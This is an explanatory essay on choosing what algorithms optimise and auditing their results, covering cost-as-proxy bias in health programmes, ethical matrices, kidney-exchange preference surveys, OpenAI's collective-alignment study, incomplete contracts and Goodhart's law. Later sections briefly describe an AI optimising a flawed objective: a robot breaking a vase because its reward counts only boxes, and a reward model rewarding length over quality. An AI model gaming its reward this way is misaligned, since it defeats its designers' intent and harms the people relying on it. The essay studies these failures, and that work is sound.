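# Choosing what an algorithm optimises and auditing whether its results match the intended values

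## What an algorithm optimises, and when that choice can be judged

Hospitals, welfare offices, schools, banks and social media companies use algorithms to rank or score people or posts, and sometimes to decide about them outright. Every such algorithm has an objective, which is the quantity, with its weights and constraints, that its developers built it to maximise or minimise. Developers need an objective that a computer can calculate from recorded data, but few datasets record what people want from the algorithm, such as healthier patients, fair grades or a feed worth reading, so they pick a stand-in. Evaluators can judge that choice before the algorithm goes into use (ex ante) or by its results afterwards (ex post), using different evidence in each case.

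### From a value to an outcome

Many US insurers and hospital groups run programmes that offer extra care to their sickest patients. Suppose one insurer's programme employs nurses who visit patients at home, sort out their medicines and get them appointments, but has places for only a few percent of the insurer's members. The insurer wants an algorithm to help decide who gets a place.

The chain starts with an intended value, which is what the people responsible for the algorithm, or the people it affects, want it to achieve. Here they want members whose health is about to get worse to receive help in time. That goal depends on health need, which no database records. Social scientists call such an idea a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes constructs as abstractions that nobody can observe directly, and a measurement model as the statistical link between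 a construct and the data. Building that link takes more than one choice. In an example from *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), a firm that wants its hiring tool to measure "employee quality" might choose past salary, and must then define past salary, perhaps as the average over three years. People whom earlier employers underpaid would then look like worse employees.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a construct. The target variable is the recorded quantity that developers train an algorithm to predict, and in extra-care programmes it has often been next year's medical costs. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health care organisations, explains that cost looks like a reasonable proxy for future health needs because no dataset has a column for those needs and sick people do run up bills. *Bridging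 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that much health care data exists to support insurance billing, so predicting cost is more a natural consequence of how institutions keep records than a naive mistake.

Developers then fit a model to past records. The model is a function that predicts a member's cost from what the insurer knows about them today (age, diagnoses, prescriptions). Training adjusts the function to minimise the average error between predicted and recorded costs. Strictly speaking, that error is the objective, and it includes no measure of health.

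A decision rule turns a score into an action. In the programmes that Obermeyer and his co-authors describe, people with the top few percent of scores are fast-tracked into the programme, and those in the bottom percentiles are no longer considered. Liu and her co-authors write the usual rule as "act if *R*(*X*) > *t*", where *X* is the recorded facts about a person, *R*(*X*) is the predicted risk and *t* is the cut-off. The choice of *t* may depend on the number of places or on which mistakes are considered worse. In an emergency department, a needless quick examination does little harm but a missed critical condition may be fatal, so Obermeyer and colleagues worry most about the misses there. Places in an extra-care programme are scarce and expensive, and each one given to a member who does not need it is unavailable to a member who does.

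The outcome, which comes last, is what happens to people after the decision. The treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with the decision and what it would have been without it. If *Y*(1) is a member's health with the programme and *Y*(0) is the same member's health without it, the effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but no record can contain both values.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

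An algorithm's results can fail to match the intended values because of a fault in the target variable, the prediction or the decision. A fault in the target variable is the hardest to notice, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an insurer's members belong to two groups. Members of group A cost $1,000 a year for each chronic condition they have. Members of group B cost $750 per condition, because they get less care for the same illness. A member of A with three conditions and a member of B with four both cost $3,000, so a cost predictor with no error would rank them equally, even though the member of B is sicker. If the cut-off for the programme is $3,000, a member of A qualifies with three conditions, but a member of B needs four. At any given predicted cost, members of B have a third more conditions than members of A.

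| Member | Chronic conditions | Yearly cost, and the perfect prediction of it | Prediction at a flat $875 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | $3,000 | $2,625 |
| Group B | 4 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| Group B | 3 | $2,250 | $2,625 |

The insurer's data scientists could keep testing this predictor without finding a problem, because its error is zero in both groups and members with the same score have the same costs whichever group they belong to. Testing accuracy on the target variable cannot show that the target is wrong, because these tests only measure how closely the predictions match that variable.

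Accuracy can even do harm. The last column of the table shows a cruder predictor that knows nothing of the groups and charges everyone $875 per condition, the average if both groups are equally common at every level of illness. It gets every single member's costs wrong. It also ranks members by how many conditions they have, which is much closer to what the insurer wanted, and each improvement in its cost predictions would make that ranking worse. (Deleting group membership from a real dataset does not buy this result. The cost predictor that Obermeyer and his co-authors examined in a 2019 study of a US health care algorithm used no race or income variables, and still predicted the cost differences between Black and White patients accurately.)

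Label choice bias is systematic error that arises because the target variable, which data scientists also call the label, differs from the construct, and differs more for some groups than for others. Obermeyer and colleagues report that it is the most common source of bias in the algorithms they have studied. Those algorithms came from organisations that agreed to work with them, so the sample may not be representative. The same problem also occurs well beyond care programmes. Clinics want to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but they train their models on all missed appointments, including those of patients who had no way to get there. Courts want to predict who will commit another crime, but the records show who was arrested again. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues,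 2022) treats this as a question of validity, meaning whether a measure closely reflects the concept its designer had in mind. Police arrest some racial groups more than others even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts re-arrest accurately can still be quite inaccurate about crime.

In the $3,000 example, cost is a skewed measure of need from the beginning, but a proxy can also be accurate at first and get worse later. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it. For example, cost might track need closely until clinics learn that higher bills move their patients up the list.

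### Bad predictions, and good ones that do not help

Sometimes an algorithm has the right target but estimates it poorly. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin and uses the absorption to estimate blood oxygen, which is what the doctor wants to know. It performs poorly in Black patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues say this is probably because its makers calibrated it mostly on White patients. An algorithm can also perform poorly across the whole population. Liu and her co-authors cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model failed to flag 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

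Ordinary accuracy tests catch this kind of failure if the test data resemble the people the algorithm will be used on, but the data often don't. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Coston and colleagues describe lending research in which the gaps in accuracy between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

In the remaining case, the target is right and the prediction is good, but acting on it achieves nothing. Liu and her co-authors use two examples to distinguish decisions that need only a forecast from those that require knowing what an action will do. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because an umbrella keeps anyone dry when it rains. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how it will affect this patient, not just how ill the patient will become.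 Extra-care programmes are like the drug, because deciding whom to enrol requires knowing whom the programme will help.

*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a programme for high-risk patients in Camden, New Jersey. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers selected hospital patients with a recent earlier admission, at least two chronic conditions and hardships such as homelessness or addiction, then sent nurses and social workers to visit them after discharge. The trial randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Staff selected patients by a written rule rather than a trained model, but the rule identified people at high risk, as a good model would: 61.7% of those in usual care were readmitted within 180 days. Patients in the programme received 7.6 visits on average, but their readmission rate was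 about the same, at 62.3%.

The trial's confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about six percentage points, but it does not rule out a smaller one that could still matter to patients. The programme also fell short of the Coalition's own goals, as only 28% of patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), some of them Coalition staff, re-analysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that greater participation went with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. That is a reason to doubt that the programme was useless for everyone, but it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because patients who take up more visits may differ in other ways from those who take up fewer.

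The same difficulty arose in unemployment services with an actual predictive model. Some US states predict how long people who claim unemployment benefit will stay on it, and require those with long predicted stays to attend training and job-search services. Liu and colleagues draw on a 2003 study of one such system, whose model predicted this more accurately than earlier ones. Predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so an even more accurate forecast would not have solved the problem.

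### Before launch and after

This section borrows the terms ex ante and ex post from the evaluation of public programmes. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) calls an evaluation ex ante if it takes place before an intervention begins and ex post if it takes place after the intervention's completion. An algorithm that scores members every month has no completion date, so the more useful dividing point is its launch. Ex ante evaluation then judges an algorithm's objective and likely effects before deployment, and ex post evaluation judges the algorithm by the decisions and outcomes it has produced in use.

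The insurer can easily change what its model predicts before launch. It can train separate models to predict costs, chronic conditions and emergency admissions from the same old records, then compare the lists of people each would enrol. This is close to ex ante appraisal, which the OECD (2023), in a glossary for a survey of its members, defines as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of alternative ways to meet an objective. According to ERA-LEARN's *Evaluation types and timing*, an ex ante evaluation may also challenge how clearly the planners have set out their objectives and how plausible those objectives are. Coston and colleagues suggest starting by asking the people responsible what they would want to know from an oracle that could answer anything about the future, then comparing their answer with the outcomes in the records. For a child-protection hotline, the oracle question might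 be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records show whether somebody phoned the hotline about the child again, and people phone more often about poor families and families of colour even when the underlying risk is the same.

Before launch, an algorithm's effects can only be forecast from records of what happened under the old way of deciding. A forecast can't settle how staff will respond to the scores. In one large pilot that Liu and her co-authors mention, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

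Evaluators can observe the effects after launch, but by then people have already borne them. A member of group B whom the cut-off excluded has gone a year without the nurse. The effects are also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision. In Camden, an evaluator who looked only at patients in the programme could have credited it with a drop of 38 percentage points in the probability of a hospital admission between the six months before enrolment and the six months after. Finkelstein and colleagues found a similar drop in the comparison group. The Coalition enrolled people at their worst moment, after which most people have fewer admissions with or without help, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean. Measured against a baseline of 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the same patients' probability of admission rose by 29 percentage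 points.

Each break in the chain can be found at a different stage. Anyone who knows that group B gets less care can find the flaw in the cost target before any code is written. Testing the model on old records will reveal much of its prediction error, but not the errors that arise when the population changes. A planner can estimate in advance whether the decision helps, but can only find out by acting on it, ideally in a randomised pilot that measures the effects while exposing few people to the risk.

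People first have to find out what they want and write it down, even though formal results show that a written objective leaves things out. They then choose the quantity the algorithm will predict and test the objective before launch. Once the algorithm is running, they audit its outcomes and work out which values its decisions imply, in social media feeds and language models as well as in hospitals and welfare offices. Somebody must then have the authority to correct any mismatch between those values and the intended ones.

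## Finding out what is wanted and writing it down

Suppose a city council repairs the boilers in the flats it rents out. Its engineers can visit about 60 homes a day, which is usually enough, but on a freezing day 150 tenants may report broken heating. The council plans to have an algorithm rank the requests. Before choosing what the algorithm should predict, the council has to work out what it wants from the ranking and write that down precisely enough that someone could later show the ranking had failed to achieve it.

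### Who is affected, and what they fear

The council should start by naming the decision, which here is whose boiler an engineer visits next. Naming the algorithm is not enough, because the same score can serve very different decisions. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neil, 2023), a note for the OECD's competition committee, gives the example of a risk score for type 2 diabetes. A doctor can use the score to keep a patient well, and an employer can use it as a pretext for not hiring that person.

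Next comes a list of everyone the decision affects. O'Neil, a data scientist whose company audits algorithms, builds this list by asking "for whom does this fail?" and records the answers in a table called an ethical matrix. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the website of a California State Assembly committee, breaks the work into four steps. The auditor lists the groups inside and outside the organisation, gets concrete legal or ethical concerns from them, colours the table to mark the biggest risks and trade-offs, and then develops statistical tests and remedies for those risks. Part of the council's matrix might look like this, with words in place of colours:

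| | Too long without heating | Unfair treatment | Cost and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants who are old or ill, or have a baby | High: the cold could put them in hospital | Medium: they have to prove an illness to get priority | Low |
| Tenants who speak little English | High: they may describe the fault badly and rank too low | High: they wait longer than neighbours in the same position | Low |
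| Other tenants | Medium: more urgent cases keep overtaking them | Medium: neighbours may exaggerate to jump the queue | Low |
| Engineers | Low | Low | High: long drives between urgent jobs |

O'Neil turns each important cell into a sentence saying that it would be a problem if a particular group did worse on a particular outcome, then decides how to measure it. Suppose a hiring algorithm scores candidates from 1 to 100 and sorts them into three tiers, and managers choose whom to interview. An auditor worried about bias against women could compare average scores, the share of women and men in each tier, or the share who get an interview. The choice matters because women and men could have the same average score while managers still invite fewer women. O'Neil admits that the method suits narrow uses like hiring much better than ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed, which she thinks nobody can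 audit comprehensively. For those, she would examine one serious pairing of group and outcome at a time, such as teenagers and disordered eating.

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, link people's interests to features of the algorithm itself. Their auditor scores the algorithm on metrics such as accuracy, societal bias and transparency. Separately, the auditor rates how much a bad score on each metric would threaten each interest, and puts the ratings in a relevancy matrix. Their example is an algorithm that grades students' essays:

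| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance |

Transparency is somewhat relevant to discrimination because the developer might use students' essays to update the algorithm, which could worsen a bias. An auditor then looks for cells where relevance is high and the algorithm scored badly. For example, if students don't know what happens to their essays, the auditor flags a threat to privacy. The relevance ratings depend only on the context, so another auditor can reuse them for a different essay grader in similar schools.

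Both tables list harms, so the council also has to write down what the service is for. It also has to choose between conflicting aims. For example, sending engineers to the sickest tenants first means longer drives, so fewer boilers are repaired by the end of the day. Colouring a cell red records a priority, but whoever fills in the table chooses the colours. O'Neil recommends giving that job to a review board on which the people affected are well represented. Researchers have also tried to gather priorities from much larger groups.

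### Choosing between patients

In pairwise comparison, a popular method, people repeatedly choose between two made-up cases, and a statistical model estimates what mattered to them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this on kidney exchanges. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a medical match. An exchange looks for two or more such pairs who can swap donors, and its algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. When several sets tie, the standard algorithm's choice depends on technical details of the software.

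The researchers wanted to use human values to break these ties. They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which patient characteristics a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Behaviour that affects health (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) came next. The researchers gave each characteristic two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The eight resulting patient profiles form 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged every pair, making 8,092 choices.

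To turn the choices into weights, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each profile *i* a score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003. According to the model, about 81% of participants would choose the first patient over the second, since 1 / 1.236 ≈ 0.81. The scores therefore reflect how widely people agree about who should come first, and the researchers warn against taking a score four times as high to mean that saving that person is four times as important.

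Nobody had asked participants whether they would save one favoured patient rather than two others, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches the solutions with that many transplants for the one with the highest total score.

In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm and the adapted one both matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all profiles about equally, whereas the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Nearly all of this difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The adapted algorithm's way of breaking ties would sharply reduce the chance of a kidney for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood. The exact scores mattered very little. When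 the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the algorithm matched almost the same proportion of each profile.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights on real patients. They would want a real exercise to involve patients, donors and surgeons and to include more than two possible ages.

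### Letting models vote

The kidney study pooled everyone's choices into a single set of scores. WeBuildAI, a framework that Lee, Kusbit and colleagues published in 2019, first models each participant separately. They applied it to a service that transports donated food, where the recipients in most need may be a long way from the donor. Each participant's model predicts how they would rank the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count then combines the rankings.

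With three candidates, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose five models each rank three possible recipients for a van-load of bread. Three of them rank a nearby shelter first, a distant food bank second and a school third. The other two rank the food bank first, the school second and the shelter last. The food bank wins with seven points to the shelter's six, even though the shelter has most of the first places.

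Small changes can reverse that result. If the school drops out, the shelter beats the food bank by three votes to two, even though no model had put the school first. If two more people join who agree with the original three, the shelter wins by ten points to nine. Someone therefore has to decide how many donors, volunteers and recipients get a model, and which voting rule combines them. A supporter of the Borda count would point out that nobody ranked the food bank last, while a supporter of majority rule would reply that most voters preferred the shelter. More data on people's preferences would not settle that argument, because it is about how to combine those preferences fairly.

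### Asking the public about a language model

Developers of language models have many more decisions to cover. Some publish a behaviour specification, a document setting out how their model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and the company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to compare it with what the public wants.

About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them living in the US. They did not have to read the Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. OpenAI then gave the Spec to one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers accordingly. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy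 theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker was earlier trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Where the wording is vague, the ranker may side with the public only because of that training, in which case the 80% overstates how well the Spec's text matches the public's views.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, partly with a reasoning model and partly by having a researcher read the responses. The automated method could handle far more data but missed some things, including the researcher's inference that people would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had some reason to overrule the participants, who had judged single answers and had no reason to consider broader risks, such as how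 a permissive rule might aid mass political manipulation. But OpenAI never showed the participants the final proposals, so it could not confirm that it had understood their views.

There does not seem to have been a second round, though OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company said at the time that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

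### Asking the same person twice

A survey that asks each question once relies on people giving the same answer next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving people 60 choices about which patient should get a kidney in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. These people almost never changed their answers to the three easy repeated choices, but on the three hard ones, 12% to 14% of responses differed from the person's more common answer.

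Those percentages count responses. The share of people who changed their minds at least once was far higher, since only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six choices. The percentages also can't exceed 50%, because nobody can go against their own more common answer more than half the time, so 14% is more than a quarter of the maximum.

People spent longer on the answers that broke their usual pattern, so haste does not seem to explain them. Their answers varied most when a model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores. Some people may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case their underlying views could be stable. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but reply that the choice would still matter to the patients.

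They also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people. Much of that disagreement probably comes from fitting a model to so few answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule and trained models on those, the models agreed with each other only 88.6% of the time.

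The researchers acknowledge that one-off surveys are still useful. If one option is clearly ahead, asking once may be enough. For decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, they want surveys to repeat the difficult questions. Unfortunately, those are also the most informative questions, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

### Reasons that a list of weights leaves out

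Repeating the questions will not help if the model can't represent how people reason. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, who each talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. Many models of moral preferences are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Half the interviewees used thresholds or other steps that don't fit this pattern. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no question, because they saw the suffering as enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. A linear model has to count the second child as much as the first. Others cared about dependents only if they were young, so the importance of one feature depended on another. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview.

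There is still a reasonable case for simple models. Some of the same interviewees added up points for each patient, and many chose weighing and adding as the strategy closest to their own. People can also inspect a short list of weights more easily than a neural network. Each interviewee made only three choices, too few to show how often a linear model would pick the wrong patient. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the order of the profiles mattered but the exact weights did not, so slightly wrong weights may do no harm if the order is right. However, a model that gets a threshold wrong can put patients in the wrong order.

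The results also depend on who answers. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. In one of the hard choices that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, 52.9% of all responses favoured patient A, so a slightly different sample might have favoured patient B. Pooling responses can also drown out a minority that disagrees every time. (Watching what people do is no easy way out, since what they click on in a feed often differs from what they say they want.)

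Keswani and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue until its members agree on a policy. Participants may change their minds for good reasons before anyone records their answers. Someone still has to select the group, though, and discussion takes more time than a survey.

The best argument for asking people what they want is that the alternative is harder to scrutinise. In most kidney exchanges, according to Freedman and colleagues, a committee sets the weights ad hoc, and outsiders often cannot see how. A survey has faults too, but other people can examine and dispute its questions and answers.

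### One page for the boiler service

Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in who saw housing advertisements on its platforms turned a concern into numbers in roughly the way the council needs. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the settlement defined the harm as unequal display by race and gender, and measured it by comparing the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it. The targets tightened over time under an independent monitor.

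Suppose the council has interviewed tenants and engineers from every row of its matrix, asked them to rank pairs of invented requests, and repeated the close pairs two weeks later. Nearly everyone puts a household with a newborn baby ahead of a healthy couple, and sticks to it. But they waver over whether a healthy family that has waited four days should go before an ill tenant who called an hour ago. The survey has not settled this, so a panel of tenants, engineers and councillors decides, and the council records that the panel made the decision.

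The page begins by stating that no tenant should come to harm because their heating has failed, and that waiting times should depend on tenants' need, not on how well they describe the fault. Three statements make this intended value checkable.

| Statement | How the council checks it | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Households with a baby, someone over 75 or a listed illness have heating again within 24 hours of reporting the fault. | Each winter month, staff phone 200 of these households at random and ask when the heating came back on. | 16 or more of the 200 waited longer than 24 hours. |
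| 2. Tenants who need an interpreter wait no longer than other tenants with the same need. | For a random sample of requests, a trained call handler rates the need afresh, with an interpreter where necessary, and staff compare waiting times. | At any level of need, the median wait is more than three hours longer for tenants who need an interpreter. |
| 3. No tenant waits more than five days. | Staff list every request that has been open for more than five days. | There is one such request. |

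Staff phone the households because the council's records show only when an engineer closed a job, and a boiler can fail again an hour later. The limit of 16 allows for chance variation between samples. The council will tolerate 5% of these households waiting too long, which would average 10 in a sample of 200. At that rate, a sample would contain 16 or more in fewer than one month in twenty. However, a true rate of 7% would usually go unnoticed in any single month.

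For the second statement, the call handler must not see the algorithm's score. If the algorithm underestimates the need of tenants who speak little English, comparing them with others who have the same score would hide the problem the council is looking for.

The third statement protects tenants with less urgent requests, who could be left waiting for as long as more urgent ones kept arriving if the algorithm ranked by need alone. During a long cold spell, the council might fail to meet this statement whatever algorithm it used, because it has too few engineers. The panel therefore adds a rule that the first statement takes priority if the council cannot meet all three, and that engineers' driving time is the first thing to give way. The page ends with the panel members' names, the groups they consulted and the date. The council publishes it before the algorithm ranks its first request, so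 that nobody can change the limits unnoticed after seeing the results.

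## Why a written objective leaves things out

The council's page about its boiler service doesn't mention gas. An engineer who smells gas on the stairs will still stop and report it, even if the next tenant then waits longer than 24 hours, and nobody at the council would call that a failure. The panel did not have to think of gas because it could rely on engineers to know what to do. An algorithm that ranks requests by the three statements on the page doesn't have that knowledge, so anything the panel forgot is missing from its objective.

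### Contracts have gaps too

Lawyers and economists have studied the same problem in contracts for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses that work to explain why objectives go wrong. A complete contract would specify what each side owes the other in every circumstance. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it omits exceptions that both sides intend. The farmer doesn't have to deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, and the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas.

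People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, and because drafting a clause for every possibility costs more than it is worth. Some things matter to both sides, but no court could verify them. Sometimes both sides expect to know more later, so they leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons for gaps in an algorithm's objective. Developers overlook side effects, want to save on engineering costs, don't know how to make a model learn some of what they value, or plan to revise the objective later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore see faulty objectives as routine and largely unavoidable, even when developers are careful.

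Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and learns the job while the room is empty. Later somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because its reward counts only boxes. A worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract has no clause about vases either, but she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. (A current language model could probably predict that the owner would be upset, since so much human writing contains that kind of common sense. But training that counts only boxes would not reward the model for acting on the prediction.)

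A strong incentive can lead even people to break these norms. In one economic analysis that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics mislead customers about which repairs they need. The economists advise weakening the incentive when nobody can measure an important part of the job. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because the scores don't measure skills like creative problem-solving.

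### Ten engineers

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions an incomplete objective eventually does harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A machine increases a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, as far as resources allow.

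Suppose the council has ten engineers, of whom *a* repair broken boilers and *b* service working ones to keep them safe, so *a* + *b* = 10. The true utility to tenants is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra engineer on a job adds less than the one before. The council's software assigns the engineers, but its objective counts only *a*.

| Engineers on repairs (*a*) | Engineers on servicing (*b*) | Objective | True utility |
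|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

In the last row, one engineer spends one day in ten on servicing.

Suppose the council runs a pilot in which the software moves three engineers from servicing to repairs. The objective rises from 2 to 5, and utility rises from 2.77 to 3.22. This result is no evidence that the software should move more engineers. Moving another four lowers utility to 2.20, which is below its level before the pilot, while the objective keeps rising.

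The explanation is that the marginal trade-off changes with the allocation. With two engineers on repairs (*a* = 2) and eight on servicing (*b* = 8), shifting a little work to repairs adds utility at a rate of 1/*a* = 0.5 and loses it at a rate of 1/*b* = 0.125, so total utility rises. At five and five, the two rates are equal. At nine and one, the same shift adds utility at a rate of about 0.11 and loses it at a rate of 1, so total utility falls.

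Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine's changes settle down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. That need not be a disaster, because the lowest value may still be acceptable. Their main theorem says that for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves people at or below that level if the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy counts and whatever method the machine uses. The guarantee holds if, and only if, the feasible states that are at least as good as any given level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, going too far in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or bad.

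The example shows why both conditions matter. If a safety law made the council keep at least three engineers on servicing, the software would stop at seven and three, where utility is 3.04 and tenants are still better off than at the start. With a floor of one engineer, they end up worse off. Compactness fails if utility is simply *a* + *b*, since every split of the ten engineers is then worth 10 and the software does no harm by moving them. (Strictly, the theorem assumes a utility function with a value for every number, and the logarithm has none at zero or below, but the reasoning carries over.)

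Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social media feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and the community's well-being. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. In a simulation, optimising this proxy makes overall utility rise, level off and then fall. Utility eventually falls whichever two of the four attributes the proxy counts.

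### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The ten engineers illustrate Goodhart's law, but so do failures with quite different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also favours cases where the noise raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. This happens with any inexact measure, though a statistician can allow for it by expecting less of the top scorers than their scores imply.

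Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual link between its readings and storm damage will fail in a hurricane. The engineers are another example, because repairs and tenant satisfaction rose together only up to five engineers.

In causal Goodhart, a measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure does not change the goal as the correlation suggested. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgements how to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that informative answers might be both longer and better. A reward model could then learn to score answers by their length, and training against it would produce longer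 answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

A pilot can reveal the regressional kind, and the causal kind if it changes the measure rather than only observing it. It is much less useful for detecting the extremal and adversarial kinds. The council cannot learn what happens with nine engineers by trying five, and people may need months to work out how to exploit a reward.

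### When a higher score still means a better result

Several researchers have since studied when optimising a proxy is safe. They write the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to *G* as they select only cases with increasingly high *M*.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether optimising a measure still serves the goal depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly extreme gaps between the measure and the goal become rare. Wealth has a heavy tail, while adult height has a light one, since nobody is three times as tall as average. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an extremely high score is nearly always due to a large error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

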